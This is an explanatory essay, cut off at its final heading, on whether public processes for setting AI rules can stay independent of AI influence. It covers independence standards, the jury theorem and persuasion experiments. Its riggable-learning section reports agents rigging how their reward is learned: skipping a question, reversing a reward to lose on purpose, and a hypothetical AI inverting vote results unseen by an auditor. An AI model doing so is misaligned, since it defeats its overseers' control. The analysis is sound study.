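# Whether AI-assisted value-setting can be independent of AI influence

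## What AI-assisted value-setting is and where AI influence enters it

In AI-assisted value-setting, people state what values or rules an AI system should follow, and an AI helps to collect, summarise, draft or judge what they say. These systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have run such processes, and academics and independent groups have built others. Participants are usually members of the public, many of whom now regularly use chatbots as well as search engines and recommender systems (the software that picks what appears in a feed). AI may therefore have shaped their views before the process began, so it is unclear whether the resulting rules can be independent of AI influence, even when the organisers run the process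 carefully.

### Why developers ask the public

Developers' own staff have mostly decided whether a chatbot gives opinions on abortion, how far it helps with a risky request, and when it contradicts its user. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its October 2023 account of a first experiment with public input, Anthropic conceded that training a model on written principles "highlights the outsized role" of developers in choosing values, because its own employees had written the principles. The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the experiment with Anthropic, makes a similar complaint on its *Alignment Assemblies* page that, by default, a small share of the people these decisions will affect gets to make them.

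The public does not seem to favor that arrangement either. In Anthropic's first Public Record study (2026), which surveyed 51,993 Americans, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey question.

A developer that writes rules for its own product has a stake in them, because they govern its own conduct or that of its AI system. Developers hope that public input will give the rules legitimacy. A rule is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it as rightly made, which is different from merely believing that it was. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) names greater legitimacy as a key goal of a later exercise.

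### The 2023 public constitution, from recruitment to trained model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 exercise, describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to report having discussed generative AI with friends or family in the last month and having read news about it in the last four months. Pilots without this filter had produced a lot of off-topic text. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT may not have recently both talked and read about generative AI, so the filter probably excluded more people than that figure suggests, and it selected people who were already paying attention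 to AI.

Participants then used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, seven of which they drew from Anthropic's existing principles. Participants could add statements after casting at least 30 votes. The group produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that no written principle could satisfy, which left 275.

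To choose among those, the organisers used a measure with the name group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns (here it found two), and the score of a statement *s* is the product, across the groups *g*, of the estimated probability that a random member agrees with it:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other would agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Because the two rates are multiplied, a statement that one group strongly rejects scores low however popular it is in the other. The organisers worked down from the top score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution (its list of principles for Claude). That put the cut-off at 0.723, so the example statement would have just missed it. Two seed statements, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting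 individual liberty before collective welfare, failed because the groups split over them.

Staff merged similar statements and reworded them by hand. For instance, they changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), and about half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped.

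The last step was training with Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI. In this method, a grader model chooses which of two responses to a prompt better fits a given principle, and those choices guide the chatbot's training. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and did equally well on language and mathematics. It is less certain that this model followed its constitution, because they had no direct measure of that.

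### Three routes of influence

AI can affect the outcome of a process like this by three routes, and different remedies apply to each.

**Prior influence** is the effect of AI systems on participants' views before the process begins. In 2023, chatbots probably contributed little to it, because ChatGPT had been public for less than a year. Search engines and recommender systems had been in use for much longer.

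**In-process influence** is the effect AI systems have on the result through what they do during the process. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) surveyed the projects that appeared after the release of GPT-4 and found language models used in four ways. They summarise what people submit. They aggregate opinions, sometimes by writing new statements that should attract more support than anything a participant wrote. They stand in for individuals by predicting how those individuals would vote. They facilitate discussion, for example by interviewing a participant and reducing the conversation to a few values.

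In the 2023 exercise, AI influence was slight until the constitution was finished, because people wrote the statements, while the software clustered voters and chose which statements to show them. The grader model could then influence the result more, because the constitution had no rule for which principle should take priority when two conflicted.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise gave AI a much larger role. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four model-written answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Where the rankings differed, an automated loop proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the model's ranking closer to the participants'. Researchers also drafted proposals by hand, and OpenAI decided what to adopt through an internal review. OpenAI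 acknowledged that the ranking model's earlier training had probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, and that such a heavily automated process might not be legitimate enough.

Such designs may also limit what people do. Palomo Hernández (2025) argued in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind tool that generates agreements among groups with opposing political views, reduces human participation to producing and rating opinions.

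**Side consultation** happens when participants or organisers use a chatbot that has no official role in the process. Someone voting from home can ask a chatbot what a statement means or which way to vote, and an organiser can ask one how to design the entire process. Unless people disclose this use, it doesn't appear in the published data.

### What procedural safeguards reach

Organisers can try to limit in-process influence with procedural safeguards, which are rules for running the process. They can have people write the statements, as in 2023, so that no model supplies the wording. They can select statements with plain statistics such as group-aware consensus, which anyone with the voting data can recompute. If they need a language model to summarise, they can use another developer's, so that the interested party's own system does not edit the rules for itself. They can publish the raw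 inputs, as Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's exercise, released the criteria that participants had written, typos included, with a much shorter list that language models had helped to distil from them, so outsiders can check what was lost. Organisers can also take the summaries back to the participants. In one project that Lazar and Manuali describe, 84% of participants said that the AI-written statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to participants in 2025, and listed this among the limitations.

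All of these safeguards apply to the steps between a participant's statement and the final rule. Suppose that a woman has spent a year discussing politics with an assistant, and partly because of those discussions, she now thinks assistants ought to challenge people who are wrong. She writes her statement unaided. The votes go through a formula that anyone can check. She reads a summary of her view and truthfully confirms that it is accurate. Every safeguard has worked, and the result is a faithful record of a view that an AI helped to form. Her confirmation cannot reveal the earlier influence, because she compares the summary with the opinion she holds now. The residual circularity is the influence of AI on the rules for AI that remains after every procedural safeguard has worked.

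### Samples with the exposure built in

In 2023 the organisers screened for familiarity with AI but did not require anyone to have used it. In two later cases, people could enter the sample only by using a chatbot.

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published on 18 March 2026, 80,508 people took part, across 159 countries and 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews and adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. Claude-based classifiers then sorted the conversations, and Claude picked out representative quotes, which staff reviewed before publication. The interviews are a borderline case of AI-assisted value-setting because they did not ask people to vote on rules, though Anthropic says the findings inform how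 it builds Claude.

Here the product that participants already used also interviewed them and sorted their replies. Anthropic cautions that these were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it. One of them, a student in Japan, said that Claude seemed to be the one drawing the line, and that even the answer they had just given "doesn't feel like my own opinion". This single remark among 80,508 interviews shows that a participant can notice the problem while taking part, but not how common the feeling is.

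Anthropic's Public Record survey, from around the same time, included people who do not use AI. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. This is only a correlation, and people who are less worried about AI may adopt it sooner. Either way, a process that consults only users will tend to record less worry than exists among the wider public, who also have to live under the rules.

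The other case is a proposal. In August 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, called for a global public consultation through the big chatbot platforms, on the ground that nothing else can reach so many people quickly enough. ChatGPT alone had passed a billion monthly users in June. Her plan has three tiers:

- a consultation in which language models gather people's answers and produce an interim draft of a global AI constitution within months, with results by region where preferences diverge;
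- an online deliberation in which participants talk to each other in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of that draft;
- citizens' assemblies in every country and region, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts.

Landemore discusses in-process influence. She notes that if one model wrote one draft, the whole record would trace back to the lab that built it, which is an interested party. Several models in dialogue might leave a trail of disagreements for people to inspect, though a small number of labs would still control them all. She also worries that the models' own values are narrow and that the respondents may be unrepresentative. She does not discuss how regular use of these platforms may already have changed the respondents' opinions. The slower tiers would not remove that influence,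 because the members of a citizens' assembly use chatbots too.

The essay is also a small, openly disclosed case of side consultation by the designer. Landemore was thinking through how the public should set rules for AI products, and she had help from one such product, made by an interested party. In an editor's note, the magazine *Noema* states that she used Claude as an editorial assistant on the first draft she submitted, to brainstorm ways of combining the parts of her plan and to pressure-test some of her claims. It adds that Claude was not used to originate facts, and that the magazine checked the essay's conceptual originality and had people edit and fact-check it. This use of Claude was not improper, and the magazine deserves credit for disclosing it. But the assurance about facts does not settle how much Claude contributed to the design of the process.

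### An invented vote

Safeguards that keep AI out of a value-setting process may not remove the influence AI has already had on the participants. Suppose that 1,000 people, drawn by lot, meet to set rules for a widely used assistant. They vote 560 to 440 to let the assistant try to argue a user out of a view it judges mistaken. The members wrote the proposal themselves without a language model, everyone left their phones outside, and clerks counted the votes by hand. But most of the members had already used assistants for years. If 61 of the 560 would have voted the other way without that history, the proposal would have lost, and the members have no obvious way to find out whether that is so.

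One view is that this residual circularity makes the process illegitimate, because a majority that AI helped produce cannot give people a reason to accept a rule about AI as rightly made. The opposing view is that the circularity is unavoidable and should be managed, because no public can form opinions about a technology it lives with in isolation from that technology.

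## What it would mean for the process to be independent

Someone who says that the 560 to 440 vote was not independent of AI could mean at least five things: that AI had some contact with the members' opinions; that the vote might have gone the other way without AI; that the company whose product the rule governs was involved in it; that the members made the same mistakes because they relied on the same source; or that the AI was able to steer the process that was supposed to teach it what people want. The assembly clearly fails some of these tests and may pass others, so a critic and a defender can both be right about its independence if they are using different tests.

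### No causal contact with AI

The strictest standard requires that no AI system be among the causes of any member's vote. The assembly fails it, because most members had used AI assistants for years before it met. An organiser might try to fix this by recruiting only people who have never used one.

Suppose one such member has never used a chatbot. Her friends use them and pass on arguments they found there, reporters at her newspaper use one to summarise long documents, and her evening-class teacher uses one to prepare lessons. She still has a good deal of indirect contact with AI. To avoid that, the organiser would need people whose friends, teachers and news sources also avoid AI, as do their own contacts, and so on. Anyone that isolated would probably know very little about assistants, and the filter in the 2023 exercise would have excluded such a person.

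The standard also treats all contact with AI alike, so a member fails it whether her phone once corrected her spelling or a chatbot spent an hour persuading her. It therefore matters little that nobody can meet it.

### The same result without AI

Counterfactual independence is less demanding. It requires that the result would have been the same if the AI influence had been absent or different. Contact that made no difference to the result, such as the corrected spelling, is compatible with it.

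A result can stay the same even when AI changes many votes. Suppose that without AI, 300 of the 560 people who voted for the proposal would have voted against it, and 250 of the 440 who voted against it would have voted for it. The proposal would still have won, by 510 to 490, so the result is counterfactually independent even though AI changed the votes of 550 of the 1,000 members. If AI had changed only 61 votes, all in favour of the proposal, the result would not be independent, because without AI the proposal would have lost by 501 to 499. The independence of the result depends on the net number of votes AI shifted and how close the vote was, so a critic who objects to the 550 changed votes needs to apply the standard to each person's view instead of to the result.

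In either form, the standard assumes that there is such a thing as how people would have voted without AI. For the member who has never used a chatbot, "without AI" could mean at least three things:

- She does not use AI, and everything else stays as it is. She already lives this way, so her vote stays the same.
- Her friends, her teacher and the reporters don't use it either. The teacher would have prepared his lessons from a textbook, or from last year's notes, and her friends would have picked up their arguments somewhere else. Her vote depends on which of these happened.
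- Nobody ever built a chatbot. Then there is no assistant to write rules for, and the question she voted on does not arise.

Her vote is perfectly independent under the narrowest reading, while the widest leaves no vote to compare it with. The reading in between depends on how she would have voted without AI. It is equally reasonable to suppose that the teacher would have used the textbook or the old notes, and there may be no fact about him that settles which. If she would have voted yes in nearly every reasonable version of the story, it is fair to say that she would have voted yes without AI. If she would have voted yes in about half of them, there is no definite answer, even with perfect knowledge of her mind.

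A different difficulty arises when a chatbot convinces someone with a sound argument. One man used to think that assistants should never contradict their users. A chatbot pointed out that some people wrongly believe two medicines are safe to take together, and that an assistant that says nothing leaves them in danger. He checked the example with a pharmacist, saw that it was a counterexample to his view, and voted for the proposal.

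In his case the comparison is simply with the same man in the same week, without that conversation. But he might have heard the argument from the pharmacist anyway. If the chance of that was 30%, the most anyone can say is that he would have had a 30% chance of voting as he did. Suppose that 100 of the 560 were like him, that their chances were statistically independent, and that no other vote would have changed. On average 70 of them would have voted no, and the proposal would have lost about 98% of the time. So the answer to the counterfactual here is a probability.

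It is also unclear that anything went wrong in his case. He would have passed the test if the pharmacist had made the same argument first. (Whether a machine's persuasion makes a view less one's own is a separate question, about autonomy.) If a chatbot deceives a woman into a view that her newspaper would have talked her into anyway, her view is counterfactually independent, unlike his. The standard depends only on whether the AI made a difference, so it can reject a view held for a good reason and accept one produced by deception.

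The words "or different" in the definition allow some comparisons that are easier to make. For example, how would people have voted if the same assistants had existed but had declined to take positions on AI policy? Almost everything else stays the same, so this question is more likely to have a definite answer, and an experiment could in principle find it. But the answer would show only the effect of the assistants' positions on AI policy, not what people would have thought without AI.

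### Independence from the interested party

Many people who worry about AI influence are concerned that a company or its product helped to write its own rules. They would not mind if a library's search engine had helped a member find a book. Independence from the interested party requires that the developer and its AI system have no control over the result. Courts similarly hold that a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if nobody shows that the shares would have changed the judgment.

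This standard is easier to apply than the counterfactual one because it doesn't require working out how people would have voted under other conditions. It only requires identifying who contributed to the result and what they stood to gain. In the assembly, the developer neither wrote the proposal nor counted the votes. The example leaves open who chose the topic, who paid for the meeting and who decides whether the rule takes effect. A developer that did any of these would still have influence. OpenAI's 2025 exercise fails this standard because OpenAI both chose the prompts and made the final decision.

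There is a case for this kind of independence even if the developer is honest. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that a system's accuracy today does not guarantee that it will stay accurate in new areas or pursue people's ends, and that confirming either requires a check that does not depend wholly on that system. The paper is about scientific research, but the argument also applies to rules from the public, which are supposed to be a check on an assistant. If the assistant supplied many of the opinions behind the rules, the public's approval partly reflects the assistant's own output.

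Prior influence makes the standard harder to meet. If most members had used the assistant they were setting rules for, the interested party had influenced them long before the meeting. Members who used a rival's product would be more independent, though perhaps not by much, since rival developers could expect to face the same rule and would share the interest in it. Members who used an assistant run by a university with nothing to sell would be more independent still.

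### Independence among the participants

If most of 1,000 people reach the same answer separately, their agreement is good evidence for it, but if they all took the answer from one source, their agreement is worth about as much as that source alone. The French mathematician Condorcet formalized this idea in his jury theorem of 1785. The theorem applies to a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of being right, which is greater than one half, and whether one member is right does not affect the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

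For an odd number of voters *n*, where *m* is the smallest majority, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(*n*, *h*) *p*^*h* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *h*), summed from *h* = *m* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick which *h* voters are right. If three voters are each right two times in three, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 12/27, and the chance that all three are right is 8/27. The majority is therefore right 20 times in 27, or 74% of the time, compared with 67% for each voter. The gain is larger in bigger groups. When each voter is right only 51% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.62 in a group of 250 and 0.98 in a group of 10,000 (David Estlund, *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, 1994).

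The formula assumes independence when it multiplies the voters' chances together, which is valid only if one voter's success carries no information about another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee this, because voters who never influence each other may still share evidence, concepts and surroundings. *Independent Opinions?*, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2013), uses the example of jurors who are more lenient on sunny days. No juror affects another, but if one thinks the defendant innocent, the weather is more likely to be good, so the next juror is more likely to think the same of the defendant. The weather is a common cause. A chatbot that most members of the assembly use would also be a common cause, even if they left their phones outside.

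#### How many people a correlated group is worth

A standard formula in statistics shows how much a common cause can cost. Let ρ be the correlation between two participants' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. If every error has variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation, the average of *n* errors has variance (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For independent errors it would be σ²/*n*. The group's average is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller, independent group of size

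n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.01, the 1,000 members count as about 91 independent people, and at ρ = 0.05 they count as about 20. Recruiting more members would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 at ρ = 0.01 and 20 at ρ = 0.05. The 80,508 people Anthropic interviewed would also count as just under 100 if their errors had a correlation of 0.01.

A small influence is enough to produce such correlations. Suppose that members are right 55% of the time on average, and that they share a source that raises their chance of being right to 60% on half of all questions and lowers it to 50% on the other half. This gives a correlation of about 0.01. If the source moves that chance by 11 percentage points instead of 5, the correlation is about 0.05.

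The effective number does not measure how often the majority is right, as the 11-point case shows. On the helpful half of the questions, each member is right 66% of the time, so a majority of 1,000 is almost certainly right. On the misleading half, each is right 44% of the time, so the majority is almost certainly wrong. Overall the assembly is right about half the time, less often than a single member picked at random, who is right 55% of the time.

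Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more general result. They call a problem easy if members are more likely than not to be right given all the circumstances that affect them in common, and hard if those circumstances are misleading. If a member is right with probability *p* on easy problems and 1 − *p* on hard ones, the majority's accuracy approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. When 70% are easy, even a very large group is right only about 70% of the time. If a member's probabilities of being right on easy and hard problems are not equally far from one half, larger groups can do worse even when most problems are easy. In their more optimistic companion paper, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), they call voter independence "notoriously violated" but prove that, under more defensible assumptions, large crowds are still better than small groups, though fallible.

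#### Following a source without losing independence

Relying on a common source doesn't always make errors correlated. Estlund examines voters who follow an opinion leader. For simplicity, he assumes that the leader doesn't vote, which fits a chatbot. In one of his examples, the leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are each right 60% of the time. If one voter is right, the chance that the other is right is still 60%, so the jury theorem fully applies. Each voter was right only 55% of the time in a comparable case without deference, so following the leader made them more accurate while their votes remained independent of each other.

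The voters managed this because they were good at choosing when to follow. Suppose instead that a leader is right 70% of the time and that voters follow him on 70% of questions, which they pick no better than at random. Each voter is then right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, and their errors are correlated. To follow him that often without correlated errors, they would have to be right at least 70% of the time. If 10,000 voters split into 20 factions, each with its own leader, Estlund puts their effective number at 9,980 or more when the followers stay independent of each other. It could fall as low as 20 when they do not.

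In the assembly, then, the number of members who use chatbots matters less than how well they can tell when a chatbot is wrong. Estlund does not claim that real voters can do this, and he concedes that his examples may require an implausible structure. A later paper, *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023), argues that the theorem can fail precisely when a leader's opinions are reliable. That would be a problem for assistants, since people probably check a source less as it improves.

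#### Accuracy and equal say

Correlated errors matter most if the point of a vote is to find the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems as epistemic rather than procedural, meaning that they concern whether decisions are correct, not people's rights to take part in them. For someone who values the vote because it gives each person an equal say, correlated errors matter much less. Two sisters who read the same newspaper still get one full vote each. Heidari and Mohseni consider an AI that could predict an election with certainty. They argue that announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. On this view, 1,000 members count as 1,000 whatever the value of ρ, although it would still matter if the interested party had produced the correlation.

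The accuracy view also needs a correct answer that does not depend on what the voters think. Dietrich and Spiekermann set aside theories on which an opinion is correct because the right procedure produced it. The question "should an assistant argue with its users?" probably does not have the kind of answer they need. Heidari and Mohseni hold that communities settle their values partly through deliberation, and that values are not fixed facts to be discovered. If so, members' opinions may still be correlated, but there are no errors for ρ to measure. The formula would apply only to the factual questions behind the vote, such as whether people who argue with assistants end up better informed.

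### A process the AI cannot steer

The remaining kind of independence comes from research on how AI systems learn what people want. A reward function gives a score to each possible course of events, and the system tries to score as high as it can. Designers once wrote these functions by hand, but systems increasingly learn them from people. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study a system that learns its reward function while already acting to maximise it. Such a system may have an incentive to steer people towards wanting whatever is easiest to achieve.

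Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking is worth 10 points if "banker" is the answer, and medicine only 1 point if "doctor" is, so the child does better if the answer is "banker". What the child can do about it depends on the parents:

- The parents agree, but the child does not know which career they favour. Asking either of them only reveals what was already settled. This process is uninfluenceable.
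- Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, regardless of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, so the process is still influenceable.
- The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable.

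A riggable process, then, is one whose expected result depends on what the learning system does. To state this formally, let *h* be a complete history of the system's actions and observations, let π be its policy for choosing actions, and let *e*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the sum

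Σ P(*h* | π) *e*(*h*), over all histories *h*

is the same for every policy π.

An uninfluenceable process has to meet a stronger condition. The world μ must fix the probability of each reward function *R*, and the system's history may matter only as evidence about which world it is in:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*), over all worlds μ

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the child with two unpredictable parents shows that the reverse is false.

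Riggable processes can produce strange behaviour. If asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 9 points is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid where the mother's answer counted as correct. One agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", and it learned to ask neither. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it expected an average score of 4.9 from going straight for the money, but its true score was −0.1. A developer that expects an unwelcome answer from the public can likewise choose not to ask the question.

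#### Control without bias

A process can have no average bias and still be under the AI's control. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its colour loses. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The reversal creates no average bias, because there is still a 50% chance that the agent will want White to win.

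The same thing could happen with votes. Suppose that 100 assemblies each decide whether to permit something, that "permit" is the right answer in 50 cases and "forbid" in the other 50, and that every assembly votes correctly. An AI then reports the opposite of every result. The reported results are still split 50–50, so an auditor who checks whether the AI favours permission will find no bias, even though all 100 rules are wrong. To catch this, the auditor has to compare each result with the ballots. If the AI has changed people's minds before they vote, the ballots also reflect its influence, and the auditor has nothing to compare them with.

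In the invented assembly, the AI has no access to the count, so it cannot invert the result. But if the assistant's behaviour over the previous years affected how likely members were to support the proposal, the expected result depends on that behaviour, and the process is riggable. This doesn't imply that anyone rigged it. The agents in the paper know how their actions affect what they learn and choose accordingly, but a chatbot could shift a vote without intending to, for example by being so agreeable that its users come to dislike the idea of an assistant that argues.

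A process can be uninfluenceable even if members spend a weekend changing each other's minds. As long as the assistant had no effect on what they brought to the weekend or on what happened there, the outcome is a fact about the members that the assistant merely learns.

#### The counterfactual remedy and its limits

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent cannot change what was written, so the process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own message. The remedy is to tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour "if we had not turned you on". The agent can still write a message, but this won't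 affect what the envelope would have contained if the agent had stayed off.

For the assembly, the matching instruction would be to follow the rules that people would have chosen if nobody had released the assistant. An assistant that obeyed it would gain nothing by persuading people. But someone would still have to say what those rules are, which brings back the problem of the friends, the reporters and the evening-class teacher. The simulations avoided this problem because the designers picked the comparison themselves. They specified that the agent would by default have gone to the mother, so the remedy simply treated whatever she said as correct. If they had specified the father, his answer would have been correct instead. For a whole society there are many more possible comparisons, and whoever picks one has a large say in the result.

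The paper also warns that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the system can influence the modifications. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This is a difficulty for anyone who wants public control of AI, because people generally want to be able to amend a rule that turns out badly. Landemore's plan, for example, depends on later assemblies that can replace earlier drafts. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to change.

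### What a process could achieve

No assembly of ordinary people can now avoid all causal contact with AI. The process also cannot be completely uninfluenceable if the public already uses the assistant and wants to be able to amend its rules. The counterfactual remedy depends on a comparison that someone has to choose, and it is only as definite as that comparison.

Several other kinds of independence come in degrees. A result can be counterfactually independent of one feature of an assistant but not another, or survive most reasonable versions of "without AI" but not all. On factual questions, a group can count as 20 independent people if the correlation between members' errors is 0.05, and as 91 if it is 0.01. A process is more riggable the further the assistant's behaviour moves the expected result.

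An organiser could fully meet one standard, at least for the meeting itself, by keeping the developer and its model out of the choice of question, the summaries, the count and the decision to adopt the rule. The decision to adopt is probably the hardest to take away from the developer, because the developer trains the model.

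## How far AI systems already shape what participants think

To change the result in the invented assembly, prior influence would have had to move 61 more of the 1,000 members towards the proposal than against it. Several large experiments have tested how far chatbots can move people's opinions. In most, the chatbot was told to persuade, and a single conversation usually shifted opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. The shift was much smaller months later. It is less clear how much people's views change in ordinary use, when nobody has told the chatbot to argue for anything.

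### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these projects, three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The model had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, and conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect of a conversation is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

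The average effect was 9.4 points. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. Some of this effect came from the conversation itself, since GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they only read a 200-word message it had written.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but how developers finished training them could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, while ten times more computing power would add only an estimated 1.6 points. A developer could therefore change how persuasive its assistant is with an update that users might not notice.

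The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was supplying facts and evidence, which shifted participants' opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the argument in terms of the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal details about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

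When GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was not significantly more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong.

#### Compared with human persuaders

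People's opinions have always come partly from friends, newspapers and campaigners, and a chatbot no more persuasive than these might be only one more influence among many. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the persuasiveness of AI and humans in four experiments with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments were on opinions about UK policy. Participants talked by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which.

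The AI moved opinions more than every group of humans in the comparison, by 8.2 points over ordinary people, 5.6 over the top performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers, and 4.6 over elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then practised against the same AI, but it still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

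The AI's advantage probably came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Limiting it to human length and speed eliminated its lead over the coached debaters and cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

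Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. So organisers who ask people whether AI has misled them are unlikely to learn much from the answers.

### Voters in three countries

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It was instructed to be respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to what each participant cared about.

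Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. One of the researchers told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Smithsonian Magazine reported an average shift of about ten points in Canada and Poland.

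These scales measure how warmly people feel about a candidate. People can feel warmer without changing their vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election took place that day. The table gives the increase in support for the chatbot's candidate, compared with participants whose chatbot argued for the rival.

| Country | Chatbot's candidate | Increase in stated votes (percentage points) |
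|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The American effects may be smaller because most voters had already made up their minds about two famous candidates. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift in support reached double digits on the 100-point scale. A rule about whether assistants should argue with their users is probably more like the ballot measure, since few people have a long-held position on it. If so, chatbots could change opinions about AI rules more easily than the American election results suggest.

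Using facts made the chatbot more persuasive here too. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised stated support for him by 7.2 points from before the conversation to after it, but by only 2.5 points when it was told to avoid facts and evidence.

Across the three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates also made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Lin and colleagues found a similar difference when they had 12 other models write opening replies to the American participants. The fact-checker was a language model and could have had a slant of its own, but its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a separate set of articles, and a group of Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed with its judgments of the chatbots' claims. People who ask different assistants may therefore still get less accurate information about one side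 than about the other.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That might have made them more guarded, but it also means they had agreed to hear an argument, unlike someone who asks an assistant for a recipe.

### How much remains later

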